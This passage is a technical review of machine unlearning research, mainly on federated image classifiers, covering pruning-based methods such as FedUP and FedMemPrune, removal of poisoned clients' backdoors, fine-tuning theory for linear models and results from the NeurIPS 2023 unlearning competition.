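A later method prunes individual weights and does much less damage. Kundalwal, Mamta and colleagues presented it at WACV 2026 in *Federated Model Synchronization for Diagnostic Redefinition through a Novel Selective Parameter Unlearning*. It is meant for hospitals whose shared model includes a diagnosis that medical guidelines have since dropped.

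Each client scores its own copy of the model. It temporarily zeroes a random set of weights, measures the slope of the loss on images of the unwanted class, and adds |slope × weight| to each weight's score. This product estimates how much the loss would change without the weight, and corresponds to the slope term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped from their formula. Averaging over many random sets approximates a Shapley value, a game-theory measure of what one player contributes across all possible teams. The client then zeroes the 1% of weights with the highest scores and trains for five epochs on its retained images, and the server averages the clients' models once.

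The main test used images of nine types of colorectal tissue, held by ten clients with very different mixtures. The unwanted class was debris.

| What the clients or server removed | Debris | Other tissue | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.6% | 85.9% | – |
| Random 1% of weights | 23.3% | 71.1% | 1 |
| One whole layer | 0.0% | 43.4% | 1 |
| Channels chosen by TF-IDF | 2.8% | 86.0% | 5 |
| Highest-scoring 1% of weights | 1.1% | 88.8% | 1 |

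The random control shows that selecting what to prune helps both to forget debris and to preserve accuracy on the other tissue types. It also shows that a large fall in accuracy proves little, since random pruning alone lowered accuracy on debris by 61 points. One round of training without pruning barely changed accuracy on debris.

Pruning lowered the classifier's F1 score on the other tissue types only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83, and recovery raised it to 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The single round took about 28 minutes per client, while retraining took 100 rounds of about 13 minutes each.

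However, the pruned weights may not stay at zero. Each client chooses separately which weights to prune, so averaging can make a weight nonzero again if only some clients pruned it. The published algorithm also has no step that holds pruned weights at zero during recovery, which makes it a form of soft pruning.

Forgetting was much less complete on chest X-rays, where different conditions look alike. Kundalwal and colleagues removed each of four categories in turn, and the F1 score on the removed category ended between 0.25 and 0.34, compared with zero for retrained models. In all four cases, the score was 0.02 to 0.04 higher after recovery than before, even though the recovery data contained no images of that category.

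## Removing malicious clients' influence from a federated model

Attackers can poison a federated model by sending it harmful updates. Even after the server detects and excludes them, their earlier updates have already shaped the model. Wang and colleagues removed a class by having the clients measure which channels responded to it, but this doesn't work for removing attackers' influence, because attackers may refuse to help or send false measurements.

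In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) remove malicious clients' influence by pruning, using only the models that clients sent in the last round before the attackers were excluded. They assume that attackers make up less than half of the clients but may collude and know how the training works. They also assume that the server is honest and has a separate tool for identifying attackers.

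The tests cover two attacks. In label flipping, each attacker gives wrong labels to 10% of its images, using the classes that an unpoisoned model confuses most often. In a backdoor attack, each attacker adds a small white square to the corner of 10% of its images and trains the model to give them a chosen wrong label. The model still works normally on images without the square, which makes the attack hard to notice.

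### How FedUP chooses weights

Once the detector has identified the attackers, the server takes these steps:

1. It averages the honest clients' latest models, and separately averages the attackers' models.
2. It gives every weight a score based on the difference between the two averages.
3. It selects the highest-scoring share of weights in each convolutional or fully connected layer.
4. It sets these weights to zero in the honest clients' average model.
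5. It sends the pruned model to the honest clients, who train it in ordinary federated rounds until accuracy recovers.

If a is a weight's value in the attackers' average, h its value in the honest average and w its value in the previous global model, then

score = (a − h)² × w

The squared difference picks out weights that the two groups are pulling in different directions. When training has nearly converged, both groups leave most weights alone, because both need them to recognise ordinary images. Multiplying by w favours weights with a large effect on the output. Here are three invented weights:

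| Weight | Honest average | Attackers' average | Global value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.00008 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

The server would prune B first. Weight A is the largest, but the two groups almost agree on it. The published algorithm uses the signed value of w, which would rank large negative weights last. Romandini and colleagues describe the method as pruning high-magnitude weights, so they probably intended the absolute value.

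FedUP uses soft pruning, so honest clients can retrain the zeroed weights from the first recovery round. The method depends on the assumption that training on honest clients' data won't restore the attack. That seems reasonable for a backdoor, since no honest client has images that pair the white square with the attackers' label. But an attacker that the detector missed would take part in recovery and could retrain the same weights to restore the attack.

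FedUP also depends on the attackers sending malicious updates in the last round, as they do in the experiments. An attacker that poisoned the model earlier and then sent normal updates would leave little difference for the score to measure. Romandini and colleagues state as a theorem that FedUP works whenever honest clients are in the majority, but their proof is informal and assumes that detection succeeds.

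Attackers might also try to trigger pruning repeatedly so that the model never stabilises. To prevent this, the server waits a minimum number of rounds, such as ten, between prunings, and then prunes once for all newly detected attackers.

### How much to prune

Pruning too little leaves some of the attack in place, while pruning too much destroys what honest clients have taught the model. Romandini and colleagues recommend pruning more when clients hold similar data. Attackers' updates then stand out more clearly, and the honest clients can quickly restore anything removed by mistake. Their formula for the pruned share P is

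P = 0.01 + 0.14 z⁵

where z rescales the average cosine similarity between clients' last layers, so that a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0 and a similarity of 1 stays at 1. In their non-IID tests, the similarity was 0.89, so z is 0.78 and P is 5%. In the IID tests it was 0.99, so z is 0.98 and P is 13.7%, although they give the result as about 10%.

The experiments did not follow the formula exactly. For each setting, Romandini and colleagues report the share that worked best, which was 10% to 12% for IID data and 3% to 6% for non-IID data. A server facing a real attack could not choose the share in hindsight, though they say slightly higher or lower shares make little difference.

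### Results for the two attacks

The label-flipping tests used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The backdoor tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The tests had 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which 30% to 45% were attackers. The table shows the results with 20 clients, six of them attackers. "Attack accuracy" is the model's accuracy on the poisoned examples, measured against the attackers' labels, so lower is better.

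| Attack and data | Attack accuracy, before → after | Attack accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, before → after | Weights pruned | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, IID | 60% → 5% | 4% | 80% → 78% | 11% | 2 | 42 |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 37% → 11% | 11% | 79% → 77% | 3% | 4 | 75 |
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST, IID | 58% → 8% | 6% | 86% → 88% | 10% | 1 | 51 |
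| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 16% → 4% | 5% | 90% → 89% | 5% | 2 | 64 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, IID | 83% → 4% | 3% | 75% → 73% | 10% | 3 | 46 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 73% → 3% | 2% | 73% → 73% | 3% | 2 | 56 |

In the IID backdoor test, the poisoned model gave the attackers' label to 83% of the images with the white square. The server excluded the six attackers, averaged the other 14 clients' models and set 10% of the weights in each eligible layer to zero. After three recovery rounds, the backdoor worked on 4% of the marked images, compared with 3% for a model retrained without the attackers. Test accuracy ended two points lower than before pruning. Retraining took 46 rounds, about 15 times as many as recovery.

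Across all 30 settings, recovery took one to four rounds and retraining took 19 to 75. Attack accuracy always ended within two points of the retrained model's, and test accuracy never fell by more than two points. In four of the IID tests on Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy rose by two to four points, three times in a single round, probably because the attack had been lowering it. Romandini and colleagues do not report test accuracy for the retrained models or for the models immediately after pruning, so the recovered share can't be calculated from these results.

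### A bound on the number of recovery rounds

Romandini and colleagues propose an upper limit on how long recovery takes:

recovery rounds ≤ ⌈retraining rounds × share of weights pruned⌉

The brackets mean the result is rounded up. If retraining takes 46 rounds and the server prunes 10% of the weights, recovery should take at most five rounds.

They report that the bound holds in every case, but one of their results exceeds it. In the label-flipping test on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients and six attackers, retraining took 75 rounds and the server pruned 3% of the weights. The bound is therefore ⌈0.03 × 75⌉ = 3 rounds, but recovery took four.

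The bound holds in the other 29 settings. All 15 IID tests finished at least one round early, but of the 15 non-IID tests, nine used every round the bound allowed and one exceeded it. The formula assumes that recovery time grows in proportion to the number of weights removed, but FedUP targets influential weights, and in non-IID data some of these may hold knowledge that only a few clients can restore. The bound is a reasonable rule of thumb when clients have similar data, but the server should allow extra rounds when their data differ.

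### What the choice of weights contributes

To find out whether FedUP's scoring matters, Romandini and colleagues repeated the backdoor tests with three simpler methods. In each case, the server excluded the attackers and the remaining clients trained for ten more rounds.

- With continued training alone, the attack weakened at first, but some of it remained after ten rounds.
- Pruning the usual share of weights at random helped somewhat, but also left part of the attack in place.
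- Pruning the weights with the largest estimated malicious magnitude removed the attack. However, accuracy usually took eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes never returned to its original level.

FedUP needed one to three rounds to recover in the same backdoor setting. The third method probably recovers slowly because a large weight in an attacker's model is often important to honest clients too. Comparing attackers' models with honest clients' models avoids pruning many of these weights.

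Romandini and colleagues conclude that every component of FedUP is essential, but these tests do not fully support that conclusion. They did not test the squared difference without multiplying it by the weight's value, so the contribution of the multiplication is unknown.

### Removing an honest client by mistake

Detectors sometimes flag honest clients as malicious, so Romandini and colleagues also had the server prune the model to remove one honest client's influence and exclude that client from recovery. They pruned the same shares as in the backdoor tests.

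| Clients and data | Test accuracy, before → after | Excluded client's data, before → after | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, IID | 76% → 76% | 99% → 86% | 2 |
| 20 clients, IID | 75% → 74% | 98% → 83% | 3 |
| 10 clients, non-IID | 75% → 74% | 91% → 80% | 2 |
| 20 clients, non-IID | 75% → 73% | 87% → 82% | 5 |

The mistake did little harm to test accuracy. The last case took five rounds. The bound would allow two if retraining took 47 rounds, as it did in the matching backdoor test. The reported client counts suggest that the attackers stayed in the federation during this test, but the results don't include the accuracy of their attack.

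The model still did better on the excluded client's data than on the test set. Romandini and colleagues see this as desirable because the client's data was valid, but it would be a problem if the client had asked to leave. With IID data, a model that had never seen the client's images should do about as well on them as on test images, so the remaining gap of nine or ten points suggests that the model still retained information specific to some of them.

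### Comparisons with NoT and FedEraser

Romandini and colleagues also compared FedUP with NoT, which disrupts a model by reversing the signs of its first-layer weights. Both methods removed the backdoor, but FedUP recovered in one to three rounds, while NoT took 5 to 15 with IID data and 12 to 20 with non-IID data. In some non-IID tests, NoT was still two or more points below its original test accuracy after 20 rounds. NoT had no public code, so they tested their own implementation of it.

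The other comparison was with FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced as the first efficient method for removing a client from a federated model. It involves no pruning. During ordinary training, the server stores the clients' updates at regular intervals. To remove a client, it goes back to the initial model and works through the stored rounds again without that client:

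1. The remaining clients train the current model briefly and send new updates.
2. The server gives each new update the length of the client's stored update from that round.
3. It averages the adjusted updates and adds the result to the model.

If U is the stored update and Û the new one, the adjusted update is

‖U‖ × Û / ‖Û‖

For example, if the stored update has length 2 and the new one is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, the adjusted update is (1.2, 1.6). The direction comes from a model that the removed client has not influenced, and reusing the old length lets the clients train for less time than they did originally. Storing updates from every second round and halving the local training should make the process four times as fast as retraining. A survey by Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), also called *Federated Unlearning*, describes most methods for removing clients as fast retraining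 of this kind.

The comparison used a small network on CIFAR-10, with ten honest clients holding IID data.

| Method | Test accuracy, before → after | Removed client's data, before → after | Rounds | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | 56% → 56% | 76% → 56% | 20 | 54 MB |
| NoT | 56% → 50% | 74% → 50% | 20 | 0.2 MB |
| FedUP | 56% → 56% | 74% → 56% | 3 | 2.7 MB |

FedUP pruned 30% of the weights here, about three times its usual share for IID data, and accuracy on the removed client's data did fall to the level of test accuracy. FedUP's advantage over FedEraser may be smaller when measured in computation rather than rounds, because a FedEraser round can involve less local training. The network was also weak to begin with, so larger models might give different results.

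Romandini and colleagues compared the methods only on honest clients because, they say, FedEraser cannot work against attackers or remove several clients at once. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this. It used FedEraser to remove six attackers from a federation of 20 clients training on handwritten digits, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.1%. This makes sense because FedEraser needs no help from the clients it removes.

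FedEraser was still a poor choice in that test, because it was slower than retraining (490 seconds compared with 406) and less accurate on clean images (91.8% compared with 97.8%). Zhao and colleagues' own method uses the attackers' last ten updates to estimate and cancel their influence, then continues training with the honest clients. It took 124 seconds and reached 97.3% accuracy, and the backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time. However, unlike FedUP, it requires the server to have a small clean dataset.

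Pruning can also come before the attack. Alqahtani's master's thesis, *Pruning Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoning Attack Recovery*, removes filters before training begins, so any later unlearning involves a smaller model. Pruning 30% to 60% gave the best balance between accuracy, efficiency and resistance to attack.

### Keeping what the clients have in common

Removing an honest client's influence is a different problem because its data usually has much in common with the other clients' data. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should keep this shared knowledge and forget only what it memorised from the departing client alone. Removing shared knowledge would lower accuracy and do the most harm to clients with data similar to the departing client's. It would also achieve little, since recovery training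 on the remaining data could teach the model the same things again.

FedMemPrune chooses weights in almost the opposite way to FedUP. The remaining clients use their own data to compute the slope of the loss for every weight, and the server averages these slopes. It then resets the weights with the smallest average slopes, assuming weights that matter little for the remaining data are likely to hold what the model memorised from the departing client. Each reset weight gets a new random value, drawn as at the start of training, instead of zero.

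Unlike PruneFL, FedMemPrune doesn't protect large weights that have small gradients. It resets 30% to 40% of weights on CIFAR-10 and 80% to 85% on CIFAR-100, many more than FedUP does. Recovery lasts 30 rounds on CIFAR-10, 40 on CIFAR-100 and 20 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. FedUP's recovery is much shorter, partly because it removes fewer weights and partly because its learning rate is ten times higher.

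To check what the model has forgotten, Wei and colleagues give each of the departing client's examples a memorisation score. The score is the original model's probability of classifying the example correctly, minus the average probability for three models retrained without that client. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.15 after retraining, the score is 0.80, and the original model probably memorised the example. If it stays at 0.95, the score is zero, and the other clients' data is enough to classify the example.

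Average accuracy on the forget data can hide what the model has memorised. In one IID test on CIFAR-10, FedAU, a method that trains on random labels, scored 89.1% on the departing client's data, close to the retrained models' 90.3%. But on the 5% of examples with the highest memorisation scores, its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 12.8% for the retrained models. FedMemPrune scored 90.6% on all the data and 20.3% on the most memorised examples.

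Wei and colleagues then tried resetting weights chosen in other ways, with the same kind of recovery training afterwards.

| Weights reset | Most memorised 5% | All forget data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slopes on the forget data | 15.2% | 86.4% | 70.3% |
| The same, early layers only | 18.8% | 87.5% | 72.9% |
| The same, late layers only | 26.8% | 91.8% | 74.7% |
| Channels with the largest slope × weight | 23.6% | 90.8% | 74.4% |
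| FedMemPrune | 20.9% | 89.4% | 73.7% |
| None (retrained models) | 12.8% | 90.3% | 74.8% |

No rule is best on every measure. Rules that remove more of the memorised examples also tend to lower test accuracy, and FedMemPrune falls in the middle. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need the departing client's data. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It resets the weights most sensitive to the forget data, then briefly retrains the model with federated learning. Wei and colleagues did not include randomly chosen weights as a control, so it's unclear how much of the forgetting depends on which weights are chosen.

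In a non-IID test on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the most memorised examples fell from 86.6% with no resetting to 43.3% with 20% of the weights reset and 25.6% with 40% reset, compared with 15.9% for retrained models. Resetting 40% took about half as long as retraining, but above 60% the time saving nearly disappeared. FedUP's proportional bound would be too optimistic for resetting on this scale.

### How differences between clients affect removal

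Wei and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped by dividing CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to create uneven mixtures of classes. A high value of the distribution's parameter α gives the clients similar mixtures, and as α approaches zero, each client ends up with only one class. The table shows accuracy on the departing client's data.

| α | Continued training alone | FedMemPrune | Retrained |
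|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (similar data) | 99.6% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.1 | 56.4% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| Near 0 (one class each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When clients have similar data, continued training does little to change how the model handles the departing client's examples, so it still retains memorised details. When only the departing client has a certain class, continued training on the remaining data shifts the model away from that class enough to reduce accuracy on it to zero. The most extreme case provides little evidence about recovery because test accuracy was below 17% for all three methods.

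This pattern helps explain why FedUP could prune less in its non-IID tests. Romandini and colleagues also found that continued training removed attacks more effectively when clients' data differed. Recovery from label flipping took longer with non-IID data, averaging 1.9 rounds compared with 1.2 for IID data. Recovery from backdoors was faster with non-IID data, averaging 1.8 rounds compared with 2.2, although Romandini and colleagues say that recovery generally takes longer with non-IID data.

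Backdoors are an unusually easy test of unlearning because they have almost nothing in common with honest clients' data. Wei and colleagues trained one federated model with a backdoored client among ten and another with ten honest clients. They then continued training the first without the backdoored client and the second without one of its honest clients. The first model quickly forgot the backdoor, but the second model's accuracy on the removed client's data fell only slightly. A method that removes a backdoor may therefore fail to remove the influence of an honest client's data.

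The quick forgetting seems to conflict with FedUP's ablation, where part of the backdoor survived ten rounds of continued training. Attackers made up at least 30% of the clients in the FedUP tests but only 10% here, which may explain the difference. Pruning may be more useful against a large group of attackers than against a single one.

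## Unlearning by continued training alone

The simplest way to unlearn is to leave out the forget data and keep training on the rest. This requires no pruning, so the model has no pruning damage to recover from. The method is called fine-tuning in work on centralised models, and its effect is called natural forgetting in federated work. The hope is that the model will forget the excluded data once training stops reinforcing it, as networks often forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones.

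A linear model with two weights shows how the forget data can keep its influence. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned from two examples. The retained input is (1, 0), with a correct answer of 2, and the forgotten input is (0, 1), with a correct answer of 3. The weights (2, 3) fit both exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope on an example is

(prediction − answer) × (x₁, x₂)

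On the retained example, x₂ is zero, so the slope for w₂ is zero whatever the error. Continued training therefore leaves w₂ unchanged, and the model still outputs 3 for the forgotten input. A model trained from zero weights on the retained example alone would end at (2, 0) and output 0 for that input. Pruning w₂ produces the same model in one step.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would eventually bring w₂ close to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.00005. Halving it takes ln 2 / 0.00005, or about 13,900 steps, and reducing it to 1% of its original value takes about 92,000. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, speeds this up roughly tenfold, but fine-tuning often uses a learning rate of 0.01, which slows it by the same factor.

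### Inputs that overlap

Real examples share features, so suppose the retained input is (0.8, 0.6) instead, while the forgotten input is still (0, 1). The weights (2, 3) still fit the retained example exactly if its correct answer is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4.

| Procedure | Weights | Retained answer | Forgotten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | (2, 3) | 3.4 | 3 |
| Continued training | (2, 3) | 3.4 | 3 |
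| Retraining from zero | (2.72, 2.04) | 3.4 | 2.04 |
| Pruning w₂ | (2, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Pruning w₂, then recovery with w₂ free | (3.44, 1.08) | 3.4 | 1.08 |
| Pruning w₂, then recovery with w₂ held at zero | (4.25, 0) | 3.4 | 0 |

Continued training could now change w₂, but the model already answers the retained example correctly, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay the same. The right answer for the forgotten input is now 2.04, which is what training on the retained example alone gives, so the forget data accounts for only the other 0.96. Weight decay would remove that 0.96 at the same slow rate as before.

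Pruning is no longer exact either. It damages the retained answer, and after recovery the forgotten answer is too low, even when w₂ grows back. Overlap does let continued training change the forgotten answer somewhat if the original fit is imperfect, because each correction to the retained answer changes the forgotten answer by 0.6 times as much.

### The theorem for linear models

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, proved the general result for linear regression with more weights than training examples. They compare three sets of weights:

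- the original weights w_o, the smallest that fit all the data exactly
- the fine-tuned weights w_t, the closest to w_o that fit the fine-tuning data, which is some or all of the retained data
- the retrained weights, the smallest that fit the retained data

If w* stands for the true weights that produced the answers, and P for the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning inputs span, then

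w_t = (I − P)w_o + Pw*

The first term is the part of the original model that training on the fine-tuning data cannot change. In the first example, P selects w₁, and I − P leaves w₂ at 3.

Their first theorem covers retained and forget data with no features in common. The fine-tuned model has zero loss on both, while the retrained model has zero loss only on the retained data. The second theorem shows that the fine-tuned model's result is the same however many features the two sets share. Both results hold because the original model already fits the retained data, so the closest model that fits it is the original itself. Deep classifiers come close to fitting their data this well when their training accuracy nears 100%, but their loss never quite reaches zero, so continued training can still change them slightly.

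The third theorem adds a pruning step. When the forget data and retained data share no features, zeroing the weights that serve only the forget data and then fine-tuning gives the same losses as retraining. When they do share features, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the shared weights, because deleting them can raise the loss on the retained data. This increase disappears when the fine-tuning inputs span all the retained inputs, as in the last two rows of the table above, and matters most when fine-tuning uses only a small sample.

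They also experimented with a ResNet-18. The forgetting score below is the percentage of forget examples that the model gets wrong. The aim is to match the retrained model's score, not exceed it. SalUn is the wrong-label method from the section on class removal. Their own method, retention-based masking, also trains on wrong labels but changes only the weights with small gradients on the retained data.

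| Forget data | Retrained | Continued training | SalUn | Retention-based masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 100% | 8.36% | 99.78% | 99.98% |
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 5.80% | 0.18% | 2.38% | 3.24% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images | 24.75% | 0.11% | 27.75% | 23.53% |

Continued training took 2.5 minutes, compared with 82 for retraining, and kept test accuracy within a percentage point of the retrained model's. But it removed almost none of the forget data's influence. When the forget set was random CIFAR-100 images, a membership inference attack classed only 5.7% of them as unseen, compared with 49.7% for the retrained model.

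These results support the first two theorems better than the third. Both masking methods only limit which weights the wrong-label training may change. They don't set any weights to zero, so the experiments do not test whether deleting weights first would help.

### Directions that retained data leaves open

Training on retained data also fails to correct some side effects of wrong-label training. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analysed a linear classifier trained on random labels for the forget data and correct labels for all the retained data. Random labels push the classifier's raw score on forgotten inputs towards zero, the score for a 50–50 guess. After long training with almost no weight decay, the model agrees with the retrained one on every retained example but can still be wrong on new inputs.

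If the answers in the overlapping example stand for raw scores, the example shows how large the error is. A model that scores 3.4 on the retained input and 0 on the forgotten one must have the weights (4.25, 0). A new input, (0.6, 0.8), equals 0.75 times the retained input plus 0.35 times the forgotten one. The retrained model scores it 3.26, and the unlearned model 2.55. The difference of 0.71 is 0.35 times the retrained model's score on the forgotten input, so the error is larger for inputs that more closely resemble the forget data.

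Dolgova and Stich conclude that training on retained data "does not remove the forget directions". Their proof covers random labels combined with retained data, so it doesn't apply directly to continued training alone. The harm in their case is also the opposite one, too much forgetting near the forget data instead of too little. In both cases, retained examples constrain a model only along the directions they contain, so whatever the model had before, or whatever unlearning added, remains in the other directions.

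### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

If continued training changes a network too little, it might work better when the network has fewer weights. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* by removing the smallest 95% of a network's weights and then fine-tuning it on the retained data for ten epochs. The data to be forgotten was either one class or a random 10% of the training images.

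The pruning did not target the forget data and probably removed little of that data's influence directly. The pruning settings list 182 epochs of training with the weights rewound to epoch 8, which suggests that the sparse networks had been retrained on all the data before unlearning began. In a separate backdoor test, the attack still worked every time on the sparse networks until fine-tuning weakened it. So in these experiments, sparsity mainly made the later fine-tuning more effective.

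The table gives forgetting scores after fine-tuning. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Forget data and network | Unpruned | Pruned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18 | 22.53% | 73.64% | 100% |
| One CIFAR-100 class, ResNet-18 | 26.45% | 73.63% | 100% |
| One SVHN class, ResNet-18 | 11.48% | 51.93% | 100% |
| One CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-50 | 49.76% | 57.84% | 100% |
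| One CIFAR-10 class, VGG-16 | 28.00% | 34.94% | 100% |
| Random CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-18 | 0.78% | 8.37% | 24.76% unpruned, 27.64% pruned |
| Random CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 | 6.83% | 5.97% | 5.41% unpruned, 6.77% pruned |

Pruning raised the score by 51 points in the first row, but by only 7 or 8 points with ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Even the best pruned networks in the table still correctly classified about a quarter of the images in the class to be forgotten. ResNet-20, a smaller network, correctly classified only 8% after fine-tuning with 90% of its weights removed, but fine-tuning without pruning also reduced this to 17%. Scores for unlearning one class without pruning also vary widely between studies. Jia and colleagues reported 22.53% and Ding and colleagues reported 8.36% for the same kind of network and dataset.

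Continued training was further from matching retraining than the last row suggests. The fine-tuned, unpruned network got 9.9% of test images wrong but only 6.8% of forget images. The retrained network's two error rates were nearly equal, at 5.6% and 5.4%, as they should be for images it had never seen. Fine-tuning had made the network worse in general, which raised its error on the forget images to about the right level while much of their influence remained. The gap remained with pruning, at 9.7% of test images wrong and 6.0% of forget images.

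The paper's headline gain of 77% comes from a different method, which does not prune at all. It fine-tunes the full network with an added penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes:

loss on retained data + γ Σ|w_i|

On one CIFAR-10 class, the forgetting score rose from 22.53% with plain fine-tuning to 100%, but a model that only avoided predicting that class would also score 100% on this test.

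The penalty works faster than weight decay because it pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, however small the weight is. With γ at 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, the pull is 0.00005 per step. A weight of 0.01 that isn't needed to fit the retained data reaches zero in 200 steps, whereas weight decay would take about 13,900 steps to halve it. Jia and colleagues got the best results by starting with a strong penalty and weakening it, which in effect damages the model and then repairs it. For random CIFAR-10 images, this schedule gave a forgetting score of 5.35%, though test accuracy was three points below the retrained model's.

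They also found that the pruning method matters. Iterative pruning, which trains on the forget data between steps, gave the most accurate sparse networks but did not improve forgetting. Their theory supports sparsity only indirectly, because its error bound, which shrinks as fewer weights remain, applies to gradient ascent and not to fine-tuning.

### Backdoor neurons that clean data leaves idle

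Some networks contain weights that behave much like the untouched weight in the first example. Many neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, and no gradient passes through them when they do. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found in *Fine-Pruning* that backdoors can use neurons that stay inactive on clean images and respond only to the attacker's trigger. Fine-tuning does not need to change these neurons to fit clean data, and it cannot change them if they are completely inactive on that data.

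Their defence removes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that are least active on clean data, then fine-tunes the remaining network to recover the accuracy lost in pruning.

They also designed an attack to survive pruning. The attacker prunes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, then restores the idle neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes removes only the decoys. But the backdoor now uses neurons that clean data also activates, so fine-tuning on clean data can change them.

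The table shows how often each backdoor worked. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for speech and a sticky note for traffic signs.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
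| Speech, attack with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well, since fine-tuning alone hardly weakened the ordinary attack but more than halved the success of the attack with decoys. The speech results do not fit, because fine-tuning worked slightly less well when the backdoor shared neurons with clean data. The face results do not fit either, because fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor even though Liu and colleagues clearly saw inactive backdoor neurons in the network. Perhaps the active neurons changed enough to outweigh the inactive ones. Inactive neurons are an obstacle to continued training, but their presence doesn't determine whether it fails.

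### Damage and repair in the NeurIPS competition

The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition produced a wide comparison of continued training with methods that damage the model first. Its 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a network that estimates age from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) analysed seven of the eight highest-ranked entries, omitting one they could not reproduce. They describe most submissions as an "erase" phase followed by a "repair" phase. The table shows how each of the seven began.

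| Entry | Erase phase |
|---|---|
| Amnesiacs | Resets layers chosen by a rule of thumb |
| Sun | Resets some layers and adds noise to others chosen at random |
| Forget | Resets layers chosen at random |
| Kookmin | Resets parts of the network chosen by their gradients |
| Sebastian | Prunes 99% of the weights, chosen by size |
| Seif | Adds noise to layers chosen by a rule of thumb |
| Fanchuan | Trains the model towards uninformative predictions on the forget data, then separates them from its predictions on retained data |

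Six of the seven entries directly damaged the weights and then repaired them, while Fanchuan damaged them through training. Several entries picked layers at random or by a fixed rule, so they did not target the forget data.

The scoring was stricter than a comparison of average accuracy. For each forget image, Triantafillou and colleagues collected the confidence of many unlearned and many retrained models, then measured how well a simple threshold rule could tell the two groups apart. The unlearning method received fewer points for an image if the groups were easier to separate. The final score also penalised lost accuracy on retained and test images.

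Continued training alone had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods compared. It still classified 93.6% of the forget images correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. Sebastian, an entry that prunes heavily, had the highest forgetting score but lost the most to the accuracy penalty, as might be expected from the pruning. Sebastian was by far the best entry when Triantafillou and colleagues applied the methods to handwritten characters without changing any settings.

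This is good evidence that damaging a model and then repairing it can beat continued training alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the damage. The entries also differed in how they repaired the model, and the teams had tuned them to this particular score.

### Federated models and sign reversal

Researchers in federated learning have looked for ways to damage a model without access to the forget data. In *NoT* (2025), Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues reverse the sign of every weight in the first layer, and the remaining clients then train the model to restore its performance. The reversal gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, so the loss on the retained data jumps and gradients that were close to zero become large, leaving recovery training much to correct. The server can reverse the weights without the departing client's help.

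However, the server produces the same disrupted model no matter which client leaves. In the first linear example, reversing both weights and then training on the retained input would give weights of (2, −3). The output for the forgotten input changes from 3 to −3, but the forget data still influences the model as much as before.

*NoT* reports better unlearning than its baselines, which include continued training. But Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, found NoT only slightly better than continued training, both in how closely it matched the retrained model and in how quickly it recovered. They plot this comparison for a few settings. Their tables give no figures for continued training, but the figures for NoT are a rough guide to how continued training performs.

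Their own method, PUF, asks the departing client to train the current model one last time. The server then applies that client's update in reverse:

new weights = w − η × (client's update)

The update is already scaled by the client's share of the data, and η is usually 2 when the client trains alone in a special round. Training then continues in ordinary rounds without the client until test accuracy exceeds the retrained model's. PGA, another method in the comparison, has the departing client increase its loss while staying within a set distance of a reference model.

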